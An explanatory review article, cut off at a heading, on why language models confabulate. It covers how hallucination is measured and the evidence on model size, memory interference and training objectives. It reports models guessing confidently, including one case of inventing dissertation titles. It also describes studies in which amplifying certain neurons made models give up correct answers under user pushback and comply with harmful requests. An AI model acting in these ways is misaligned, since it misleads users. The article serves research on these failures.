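# Why Language Models Confabulate: Model Size, Sparsity, Training Data and Training Objectives

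## What confabulation is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false things fluently and confidently. A chatbot may get a person's birthday wrong or cite a court case that does not exist. Most researchers call this hallucination, though some prefer confabulation, a word from psychiatry. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, and researchers disagree about its cause.

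One explanation for confabulation is that the network has more parameters than it needs and keeps many weak, badly organised associations, which surface as false statements. A nearly opposite explanation is that the network has too little room for rare facts and fills the gaps with something plausible. Other researchers attribute confabulation to training and grading that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. These explanations predict different results when a developer enlarges a model, trims it or changes its rewards. Testing the predictions requires counting false statements, and different ways of counting can rank the same two models in opposite order.

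### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large models have many billions of them. The network takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model does not look facts up unless the developer has attached a search tool. It can correctly name Lima as the capital of Peru because training moved its parameters to values that make "Lima" the likely next word.

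Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to make the word that came next in the text slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the network into an assistant. At this stage the developer can also teach the model to abstain, meaning to decline a question or reply that it does not know.

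Researchers often study confabulation by changing one part of this process and observing the effect. Pruning removes weights or whole components from a network, usually after training. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In data curation, the developer chooses, filters, repeats or rewrites the training text.

### Two words and two kinds of error

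In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, while confabulation means producing a false memory without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) reports that some writers prefer the second word for language models because it does not imply that a program has sensory experience, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and describes something healthy people do when they fill in the details of a half-remembered story. The paper also acknowledges that technical papers commonly use the two words interchangeably. For language models, both words refer to a fluent, confident statement that is false or unsupported.

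Confabulations are hard to spot partly because they are fluent. Sui and colleagues trained a classifier to score how much a passage reads like a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue in which annotators or the collections' designers had separated hallucinated replies from sound ones. The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three, by 0.620 to 0.518 in one collection and 0.658 to 0.561 in another. The evidence about machines is weaker than those figures suggest, because people wrote the replies in the first collection and some of those in the second. In the third, which compares ChatGPT's hallucinations with correct answers, the gap is only 0.655 to 0.638. Still, none of these results supports treating a well-told answer as true.

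The distinction between factuality and faithfulness matters more than the choice of word. A factuality error is a false statement about the world, made from what the model has stored in its parameters. A faithfulness error is a statement that a document supplied to the model does not support. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to summarise an inspection report that says a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1934. A summary that repeats the 1932 date is faithful to the report but factually wrong. If the summary gives 1934 instead, the date is correct, but a strict checker would still mark it as a hallucination because it is not in the report. Sui and colleagues cite earlier work on summarisation in which some of the hallucinated content was likewise factual.

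The two kinds of error also involve different abilities. To name the bridge's designer without a document, a model must have stored the fact during training, so its number of parameters and how often the fact appears in the training text could both matter. To summarise the report, the model has to reproduce information it has been given, so limited storage for rare facts does not readily explain errors in the summary. An experiment in which pruned models write more faithful summaries therefore does not show whether those models also state fewer falsehoods from memory.

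Writers still group the two kinds together. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines hallucination as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without reliable grounding, which covers both kinds as well as errors of logic. The contents list of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard and AA-Omniscience together under the heading of factuality and truthfulness. Both publish a "hallucination rate", but the rates measure very different things, because the Hughes leaderboard checks summaries against a source text and AA-Omniscience tests recall without one.

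### Counting errors in short answers

Even within factuality, "hallucination rate" can refer to several fractions. On a test of N questions, a model gives c correct answers and i incorrect ones and abstains a times. For example, on the same 1,000 questions, Model A might get 400 right and 500 wrong and abstain on 100, while Model B gets 350 right and 150 wrong and abstains on 500.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
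|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 40% | 35% |
| Error rate | i / N | 50% | 15% |
| Abstention rate | a / N | 10% | 50% |
| Errors among attempted answers | i / (c + i) | 56% | 30% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | i / (i + a) | 83% | 23% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | −10 | +20 |

Model A has higher accuracy than model B but does worse on every other measure. It attempted 400 more questions, and gave 50 more correct answers and 350 more wrong ones. The extra correct answers may be worth the extra errors to someone brainstorming quiz questions, but they would not be to a pharmacist. A ranking by accuracy alone doesn't show the extra errors, and OpenAI argues that such rankings encourage developers to build models that guess.

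The two conditional rates in the table are easy to confuse. The error rate among attempted answers indicates how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. The error rate among questions not answered correctly measures how often the model states something false instead of abstaining. The denominator of this second rate shrinks as the model learns more, so a very knowledgeable model that guesses at the few answers it doesn't know can have a high rate while making few errors overall.

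None of these measures is quite the same as calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence in each, about 70 of them are correct. Testing calibration directly requires a confidence figure for every answer. A count of abstentions is only a rough substitute, because it records whether the model's confidence in each answer was above or below some threshold, but not by how much.

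OpenAI's post of 5 September 2025 contains a real pair of models much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% of answers right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors. The other fractions follow from these figures: o4-mini erred in 76% of its attempts and gpt-5-thinking-mini in 54%, while errors made up 99% and 33% of the questions each did not answer correctly. The newer model improved largely by abstaining more often, and was still wrong more often than right when it answered.

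### How the short-answer tests work

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Each question asks for a single undisputed fact, such as a name or a date, and they chose questions that GPT-4 models tended to get wrong. A grading model compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers at Google later published a cleaned-up subset, SimpleQA Verified. OpenAI reported in the same 2025 post that some models came close to 100% on the original, so it is becoming less useful for comparing the best systems.

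AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, follows the same plan with harder material. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program drafts the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, a draft question about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also test the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set is hard.

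During the test the model has no search tool and no documents. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, and they state that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A grading model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of 24.8 counts as correct and 25 as partially correct. A reply of 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that professes uncertainty counts as not attempted. With p for the number of partial answers, Jackson and colleagues compute:

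- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Their hallucination rate is thus the share of errors among questions not answered correctly, and their index is the net score from the table above. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. A different penalty would move that threshold and could change the ranking.

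The designers of these tests keep the questions that models find difficult, so the resulting rates are much higher than a user would see with everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their groupings of models to question sets of a different difficulty. The tests also tell models to abstain when unsure, which few users do. The index has a further flaw, because a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. The lowest share of questions that any model attempted was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

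Published questions can also leak into training data and inflate later scores, but this test shows little sign of this. When Artificial Analysis revised it in October 2026, the company compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

Artificial Analysis also puts each question to a model only once, so it doesn't measure whether the model answers consistently. Jackson and colleagues defend this by reporting that ten repetitions barely changed the overall index for a sample of models, but individual answers can change between runs even when the total is steady. In an example from OpenAI's post, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all of them wrong. A single run would have recorded one error without showing that the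 answers varied, which is a sign that the model was guessing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness with 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four variants in a family right. Independent errors at a 3% rate would give a slightly higher score, about 88%, so the drop may reflect nothing more than occasional errors adding up. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception, so the results are limited evidence about factual recall, but the same method would work for facts.

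### Checking long answers and summaries

A biography or a legal memo can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole text tells the reader little. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues proposed what became the standard remedy, FActScore. A language model splits a generated biography into short claims, each with one piece of information, and a checker looks for support for each claim in Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims with support. This method catches a wrong birthplace in an otherwise accurate paragraph, where a single verdict would either miss the error or count it too heavily. However, it also counts a true claim as an error if Wikipedia omits it. Because the score is a proportion, a model can also raise it by writing only two safe sentences.

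LongFact, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, addresses the last problem. Its prompts call for long answers on many topics, and its companion checker uses Google searches instead of relying on one encyclopedia. An answer's score is the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall, 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of claims that are supported, and recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. If K is 64, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.16, and scores 0.27. An answer with 60 supported claims and 15 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.94, and scores 0.86. The short answer would rank higher on precision alone. The choice of K, however, is a judgement about how much detail a reader wants.

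Summaries need a different test because they are checked against the source document rather than against facts about the world. The usual test is an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another. One example is the Hughes model on Stanford's list, which the company Vectara maintains. It reads a document and a summary and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the document supports the summary. The method takes little enough compute to run over thousands of summaries. However, it doesn't detect errors in the source document, it can mistake a legitimate inference for an invention, and a summary can score well just by saying less.

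Newer tests apply the same check to longer professional work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, models draft legal documents for 120 private tasks. Three judge models compare each draft with the source documents and a list of requirements. According to Artificial Analysis, a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. That rule is closer to how a law firm would treat an invented citation, but it gives a draft with one material hallucination the same score as a draft with ten.

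Nearly all of these methods now use a language model as a judge for at least part of the work. For the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. A judge is unlikely to make mistakes when it has a short reference answer to compare against. It is more likely to make them when it must decide how to split a paragraph into claims, or whether a search result supports a claim. Judges may also favour models from their own family, and Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges in some of its other tests partly to reduce that bias.

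### Frontier scores in late 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly, more than Claude's 36%, but gave a false answer to 81% of the rest.

Scores had risen far by September 2026, but the trade-off between knowing and guessing remained. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), with results of 30 September, reported 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Google's new model, compared with 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Per hundred questions, Argon gave about 7 or 8 wrong answers and Astra about 19, but Astra's extra correct answers made up for this, so their net scores were almost equal at 42 and 43. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026)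 reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% in Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% in Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, which left the index level.

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. It removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it, so scores from before and after that date should not be compared. The table gives results on the new set. They come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026), except those for Claude Fable 5.2, which come from the later leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* dates that model's release to November 2026. The word after each model's name is its reasoning setting, which controls how much computation the model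 uses before answering. The sign ≈ marks figures calculated from the published ones with the formulas above.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈57% | 67 | ≈12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | ≈5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | 50% | 48 | ≈17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48% | 4% | 46 | ≈2 |

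GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting also had a hallucination rate of 50%. That rate can be misleading on its own. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but makes fewer errors, because it fails to answer only about 21% of questions correctly, compared with about 35% for Opus. Argon makes the fewest false statements of the four models, but it answers fewer than half the questions correctly.

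The hallucination rate also changes with settings that don't affect the model's stored knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high. LFM3-1.7B, at 8%, ranks just behind Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

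## The view that models hold too many loosely organised associations

On one account of confabulation, a large network stores too many associations and separates them poorly. Pretraining gives it strong associations for facts that the text repeats often, and many weak ones for facts mentioned only once or twice. They all share the same parameters, so a question about a rare fact also activates related facts. If the association with the right answer is weak enough, a better-known related fact becomes the most likely output. For example, a model asked who directed an obscure film might name a more famous director. The answer sounds right because the director is real, and the network computes it in the same way as a correct answer.

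The strongest version of this view also attributes confabulation to model size. It holds that spare parameters let a network keep weak associations that a smaller one would have had to drop, much as a young brain has surplus synapses. If so, developers could reduce confabulation by trimming the network. This version makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that stored associations overlap in ways that corrupt recall, and the second is that surplus parameters create or preserve this disorder. An experiment could confirm the first claim and still find that the problem is less severe in larger networks.

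No single paper appears to state the whole view, but researchers have developed most of its parts separately. It is well established that networks store facts as associations. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) credits Geva and colleagues with showing in 2021 that feedforward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in these networks, act as memories that link keys to values. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models recall as a signal that must rise above interference from other facts. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) studied how often wrong answers are popular ones. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) comes closest to describing the error itself. In a memory with a known set of stored facts, a hallucination can occur when two or more facts interfere and the system settles on something that resembles a stored fact but matches none. The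 claim about excess size has less support, mainly from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that common associations mask rare ones more strongly in larger models.

### Interference in a simple memory

The simplest model of interference is a linear associative memory, which researchers also use as a rough stand-in for factual recall in language models. Each fact is a pair. Its key k is a list of d numbers that represents the subject, such as Milan, and its value v is another list that represents the answer, such as Italy. To store N pairs, the memory adds up one matrix (a table of numbers) for each pair:

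W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

To recall the answer to question m, it multiplies W by that question's key. If every key has length 1, the result is:

W kₘ = vₘ + Σ (kᵢ · kₘ) vᵢ, summed over every i except m

The first term is the right answer. The sum is interference from every other stored answer, each weighted by the overlap kᵢ · kₘ between its key and the question's key. Answers whose keys have an overlap of 0 with the question's key, meaning that they point in unrelated directions, add no interference. If the overlap is 1, the memory returns the same output for both questions.

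When the number of dimensions d is large, random keys overlap only slightly, with an average overlap of zero and an average squared overlap of 1/d. If the stored answers point in unrelated directions, their squared contributions add up. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) therefore gives the squared length of the recalled vector as 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps, so the noise has a length of about √(N/d), compared with 1 for the right answer. The table applies this to a few sizes. Its last column gives the cosine between the recalled vector and the right answer, which would be 1 for perfect recall.

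| Pairs stored (N) | Dimensions (d) | Length of the noise | Cosine with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

A similar ratio determines the noise in the Hopfield network, a 1982 memory model that stores patterns across units set to +1 or −1. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives the variance of the noise at each unit as the number of patterns divided by the number of units. By the simplest estimate, noise flips about 0.08% of a pattern's units when there is one pattern for every ten units, and 16% when there are as many patterns as units. This estimate leaves out feedback during recall, when errors add to the noise.

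These formulas are hard to reconcile with the claim about excess size. Enlarging d from 1,000 to 10,000 for the same 1,000 pairs cuts the noise from 1.0 to 0.32. Because the matrix W has d² entries, the larger memory has less noise even though it uses 100 times as many parameters to store the same facts. *Predictable Confabulations* applies the same reasoning to language models. Once a network meets more facts than it has effectively separate directions for, it must store them in overlapping directions, and the typical interference shrinks with the square root of the number of effectively separate directions. A larger network should then recall fainter facts. The paper presents this as a motivated assumption, not a derivation. It shares the view's explanation that faint facts are lost in noise, but makes the opposite prediction about size.

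A noisy vector can still lead to the right answer, because a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary and the right answer only has to score higher than each rival. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, calculated how many random pairs a memory can hold under that condition. The noise spreads over all d dimensions, so the noise in any one rival's score is only about √N/d. With 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the noise vector is more than three times as long as the right answer's vector, but the noise in each score is only about 0.1. The best of the 10,000 rivals scores roughly 0.4, while the right answer scores 1.

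Barnfield and colleagues proved that some linear memory can rank every answer correctly when d² is above 2N log N, and that none can when it is below. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit is about 46,000 pairs. The plain sum of matrices described above needs d² to exceed 8N log N, which allows about 13,000. These figures are rough because both limits are exact only for very large memories, but they show that a memory can tolerate a lot of random overlap before it chooses wrong answers.

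A defender of the view can reply that N also grows, because a larger network stores more rare facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts proportional to its parameter count. Suppose d doubles, so that the parameter count and N both quadruple. The noise vector becomes 41% longer, but the noise in each rival's score stays the same. The ranking would therefore be almost as reliable as before, so the view needs a kind of overlap that extra dimensions do not remove.

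### Overlap between similar facts

Similar names have overlapping keys. A network represents Milan and Turin in similar ways because the training text uses the two names in similar ways. For keys with any pattern of overlap, *TANSAR* (2026) gives the expected squared noise as the sum, over all the other pairs, of the squared overlap times the squared storage strength, provided the stored answers are random and independent of the keys. If 100 equally strong pairs all have keys that overlap by 0.3, the noise has a length of about 3.0, compared with 0.32 for random keys in 1,000 dimensions. Adding dimensions does not reduce the noise if the overlaps stay at 0.3. Well-organised keys can also interfere less than random ones, since 1,000 keys at right angles to one another in 1,000 dimensions would not interfere at all.

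The wrong answer might be a popular one because training stores popular facts more strongly. If a rare fact is stored with strength 1 and a popular one with strength 10, and their keys overlap by 0.2, a question about the rare fact returns the right answer with strength 1 and the popular answer with strength 10 × 0.2 = 2. The model therefore gives the popular answer, which is the error described in this view, without needing any surplus parameters.

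In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap has this effect in real language models. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. The researchers then tested it on real facts that it had answered reliably before and that were not in the fine-tuning data, and measured how many it now got wrong.

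Learning a million name-like locations lowered accuracy on the real facts by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random codes, the drop was between 0 and 4 points, however many facts the model learned. A shortage of storage alone should have caused similar damage in both conditions, because the number of new facts was the same. A learned habit of always answering should also have caused similar damage, because the training rewarded answering equally in both.

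Kaplan and colleagues also created two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random code. Before fine-tuning, the average cosine between the new names and real cities was 0.45 for codes, 0.58 and 0.64 for the mixtures, and 0.71 for full names. After the model had learned 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy had fallen by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the mixtures, and 10.3 points for full names.

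The graded result is strong evidence for disorder, at least in this setting. However, it concerns well-known facts that a model loses when it learns new ones, and most confabulation may involve facts that the model never learned well in pretraining. The result does not support the claim about excess size, because in Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the chance of forgetting a fact, more dimensions make forgetting less likely.

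### Popular wrong answers

If strongly learned associations displace related facts that a model learned weakly, its wrong answers should tend to be popular entities. Ni and colleagues tested this by asking six models, including GPT-3.5 and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They left three models out of the basketball test because their accuracy was too low. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the entity. Depending on the topic, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and between 20% and 40% appeared with the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did.

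The lower end of the first range is weak evidence, because about half of the wrong answers would be more popular than the truth even if models drew them at random from the same pool as the right ones. The bias is clear for basketball, where GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces had pages in a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the true ones, and the same few cities came up repeatedly. For films, the median was lower for the wrong directors (5) than for the right ones (21).

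Ni and colleagues also found that models often gave a wrong answer higher probability when that answer appeared more often alongside the subject of the question. For films and songs, this link did not weaken as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. These findings fit the view, but they would also fit a model that has not stored a player's birthplace and guesses a big city instead. They do not show that the models had also stored the right answer more weakly.

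### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues use the term knowledge overshadowing for cases in which a common association masks a rarer one that shares most of its words. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model may name Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". To measure the effect, they write a common group and a rare group of statements, which share some words but have different distinguishing parts and different answers. Overshadowing occurs when the model responds to a prompt from the rare group with the common group's answer. They divide the rate of this error by the rate at which the model answers the common prompts correctly, and call the result R.

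They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so that they controlled every association and the data contained no falsehoods. Three quantities raised R:

- P, the number of common statements for each rare one, which they varied from 2 to 100.
- L, the length of the shared and distinguishing parts together, divided by the length of the distinguishing part. One distinguishing token among six shared ones gives L = 7.
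- S, the number of parameters in the model.

In each case R rose logarithmically, for example R(P) = α log(P/P₀), where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Under this log-linear law, going from 5 to 10 common statements per rare one adds as much overshadowing as going from 50 to 100. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because the error rate cannot exceed 100%. Within the tested range, its predictions for models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary-language tasks had an average relative error of 8.0%.

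Models often seem to retain overshadowed answers, since a correction during text generation can recover some of them. Zhang and colleagues find the word that the model is neglecting, compute the next-token probabilities with and without that word, and boost the tokens that depend on it. On their own test, this raised Mistral-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5% without any retraining.

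The effect of S is the best evidence for the claim about excess size. It also agrees with an earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), which fine-tuned five models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters and found higher rates in the larger ones. But R applies only to prompts designed to make a common association compete with a rare one. A larger model could do worse on those prompts and still make fewer errors overall. The models also came from several families, which differ in more than size. The synthetic training data was tiny, so every model had more capacity than it needed, whereas real models are usually pretrained on far more tokens than they have parameters.

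Even Zhang and colleagues' explanation does not quite fit the view. They attribute the effect of size to compression, in which larger models are better at finding general patterns and so merge the rare case into the common one. On that reading, the model gets the rare fact wrong because it generalises too readily, not because it stores associations loosely. Their experiments do show that associations compete, which supports part of the claim about disorder.

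### Right answers that remain readable

The view also implies that a confabulating model often encodes the right answer faintly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such answers inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions from PopQA, a test of facts about famous and obscure subjects, and examined the cases in which the model did not rank the right answer's first token highest. They tried to read an answer from each middle layer's output, and counted the right answer as readable if its highest score across those layers exceeded the highest scores of up to eight wrong answers of the same type.

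The simplest reading method applies the network's own final step to a middle layer. It found the right answer in 23% to 42% of failures, while two other methods found it in 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. A control reader that Ruscio and Thompson trained on random labels scored 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight rival answers. The three methods often picked out different failures, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. Some confabulations therefore occur while the right answer is readable, though the share depends heavily on the method.

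Ruscio and Thompson then edited the network's final state. When they raised support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes, that answer's first token became the top-ranked token in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size did this in fewer than 1%. Lowering support for the winning rival to its typical level worked in only 3% to 8%. In these failures, support for the right answer was unusually low, while support for the rival was seldom unusually high.

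Token frequency had a smaller role than this view suggests. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state already favoured the winning token over the right one, and this preference correlated with token frequency. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the state associated with frequency, they recovered the right token in only 2% to 5% of failures.

The high recovery rate is weak evidence about what the model has stored, because the edit uses the correct answer to decide what to add. The edit worked just as well on failures in which the right answer was not readable. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct after the edit, since the first token of a name does not determine the rest. Changes in wording provide better evidence that a model can store a fact but fail to produce it. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions per model that the model got right in one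 format and wrong in another. When they copied the internal state from the successful format into the failing one, late in the network, the right token ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying states from a different question had this effect in at most 12% of cases.

The published results replace an earlier set, which Ruscio and Thompson withdrew in part after finding that their code had distorted the final state. The corrected experiments show that some stored facts are too weak to determine the model's answer, but they do not show why. The cause could be overlap with other facts, limited capacity or too few mentions in training. A further test on five Qwen3 models does not support excess size as the cause. The edit recovered 47% of failures in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 85% in the largest, with 14 billion, although the rise was not perfectly steady.

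### Separating parallel representations

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, tried to reduce a kind of disorder directly. Their method, ND-LoRA, runs the same input through several parallel copies of one model, called streams, and combines their outputs. The original weights stay frozen, and each stream gets its own small set of trainable weights. During training, a penalty discourages the streams from representing the input in the same way, so that their errors differ and partly cancel.

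The reasoning comes from investment portfolios. If P streams each have noise with variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is σ²((1 − ρ)/P + ρ). With four streams, the variance falls to a quarter of the original if they are uncorrelated, but only to 0.63 if their average correlation is 0.5. If the streams are identical, averaging them does not reduce the variance. If adding streams also makes them more alike, the variance can reach a minimum at some number of streams and rise beyond it.

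Chakrabarti and Balachundhar tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, keeping the number of trainable weights and the amount of training data fixed. They report that hallucination fell by up to 25.6%, and by an average of 14.6% across six tests when they chose the best number of streams for each test.

| Test | Best number of streams | Score | Change from one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
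| HaluEval, summaries | 4 | 0.502 | +25.6% |
| HaluEval, questions | 4 | 0.451 | +23.4% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 4 | 0.516 | +12.8% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 2 | 0.442 | +9.5% |
| MemoTrap | 8 | 0.689 | +8.8% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 2 | 0.269 | +7.3% (not significant) |
| NQ-swap | 8 | 0.554 | +0.8% |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.192 | none |
| PopQA | 1 | 0.111 | none |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.066 | none |

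The percentages are relative rises in test scores, not falls in the error rate. On the summary test, the score rose from about 0.40 to 0.50, so errors fell from about 60% to 50%, or by a sixth. HaluEval asks a model to judge whether a given text contains a hallucination, and guessing would score about 0.5, so the largest gains in the table brought a very small model up to roughly chance level.

The method did not improve factual recall, as a single stream did best on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which ask for facts from memory. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar expected this, because their theory mainly concerns faithfulness to a supplied text and the method adds no knowledge. The view about loose associations mainly concerns stored facts, so the study has little bearing on its central case.

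Two further results leave it uncertain whether the separation itself produced the gains. To test for causation, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar swapped pieces of internal state between streams, which made the streams more alike. Scores on three tests fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, though the drops were statistically significant. In another comparison, the version with the most distinct streams gained 4.9%, while a version with more similar streams gained 12.8%, though the latter's added weights and penalty applied only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

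Even if separation does help, it is between several representations of the same input, whereas on this view, confabulation comes from overlap between different facts. The study therefore shows that some errors shrink when a model averages less similar computations, which is only indirect evidence of disorder. It provides no evidence of excess size, because the model stayed the same size and the method added parallel computation instead of removing anything.

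### A small group of neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that a small number of neurons (single units in the feedforward layers) carry much of the signal that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. If confabulation came from disorder throughout the network, its traces might be spread more widely. They asked six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the answer itself, then trained a classifier to tell wrong answers from right ones, with a penalty that pushed it to use as few neurons as possible.

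H-neurons, the neurons selected as signs of hallucination, made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On new TriviaQA answers, half of them wrong, classifiers that used H-neurons identified 70% to 84% correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, five of the six H-neuron classifiers did better than random neurons, with accuracies from 72% to 97%. The one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, which is worse than guessing.

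The number of neurons is small partly because the method's penalty would favour a few strong predictors even if thousands of other neurons carried similar information. These neurons may also predict false answers without causing them, so Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3 and observed the models' behaviour. Higher activity generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user objected and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that H-neurons promote a general tendency to comply, which includes giving an answer when the model has none. None of the four behaviours is an error in ordinary factual recall, so the evidence linking these neurons to confabulation remains partly correlational.

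Gao and colleagues investigated when the neurons acquired this role by applying the same classifiers to the base models, which have had no post-training. The classifiers still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In most of the models, post-training had changed the H-neurons less than it changed a typical neuron. The signal therefore appears to originate in pretraining. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining objective, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true.

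A compact signal for compliance is better explained by what training rewards than by tangled storage, though storage could still be tangled elsewhere in the network. The comparison of model sizes also counts against the claim that models hold too many associations. When Gao and colleagues increased the activity of the H-neurons, compliance rose faster on average in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones.

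## The comparison with synaptic pruning in the brain

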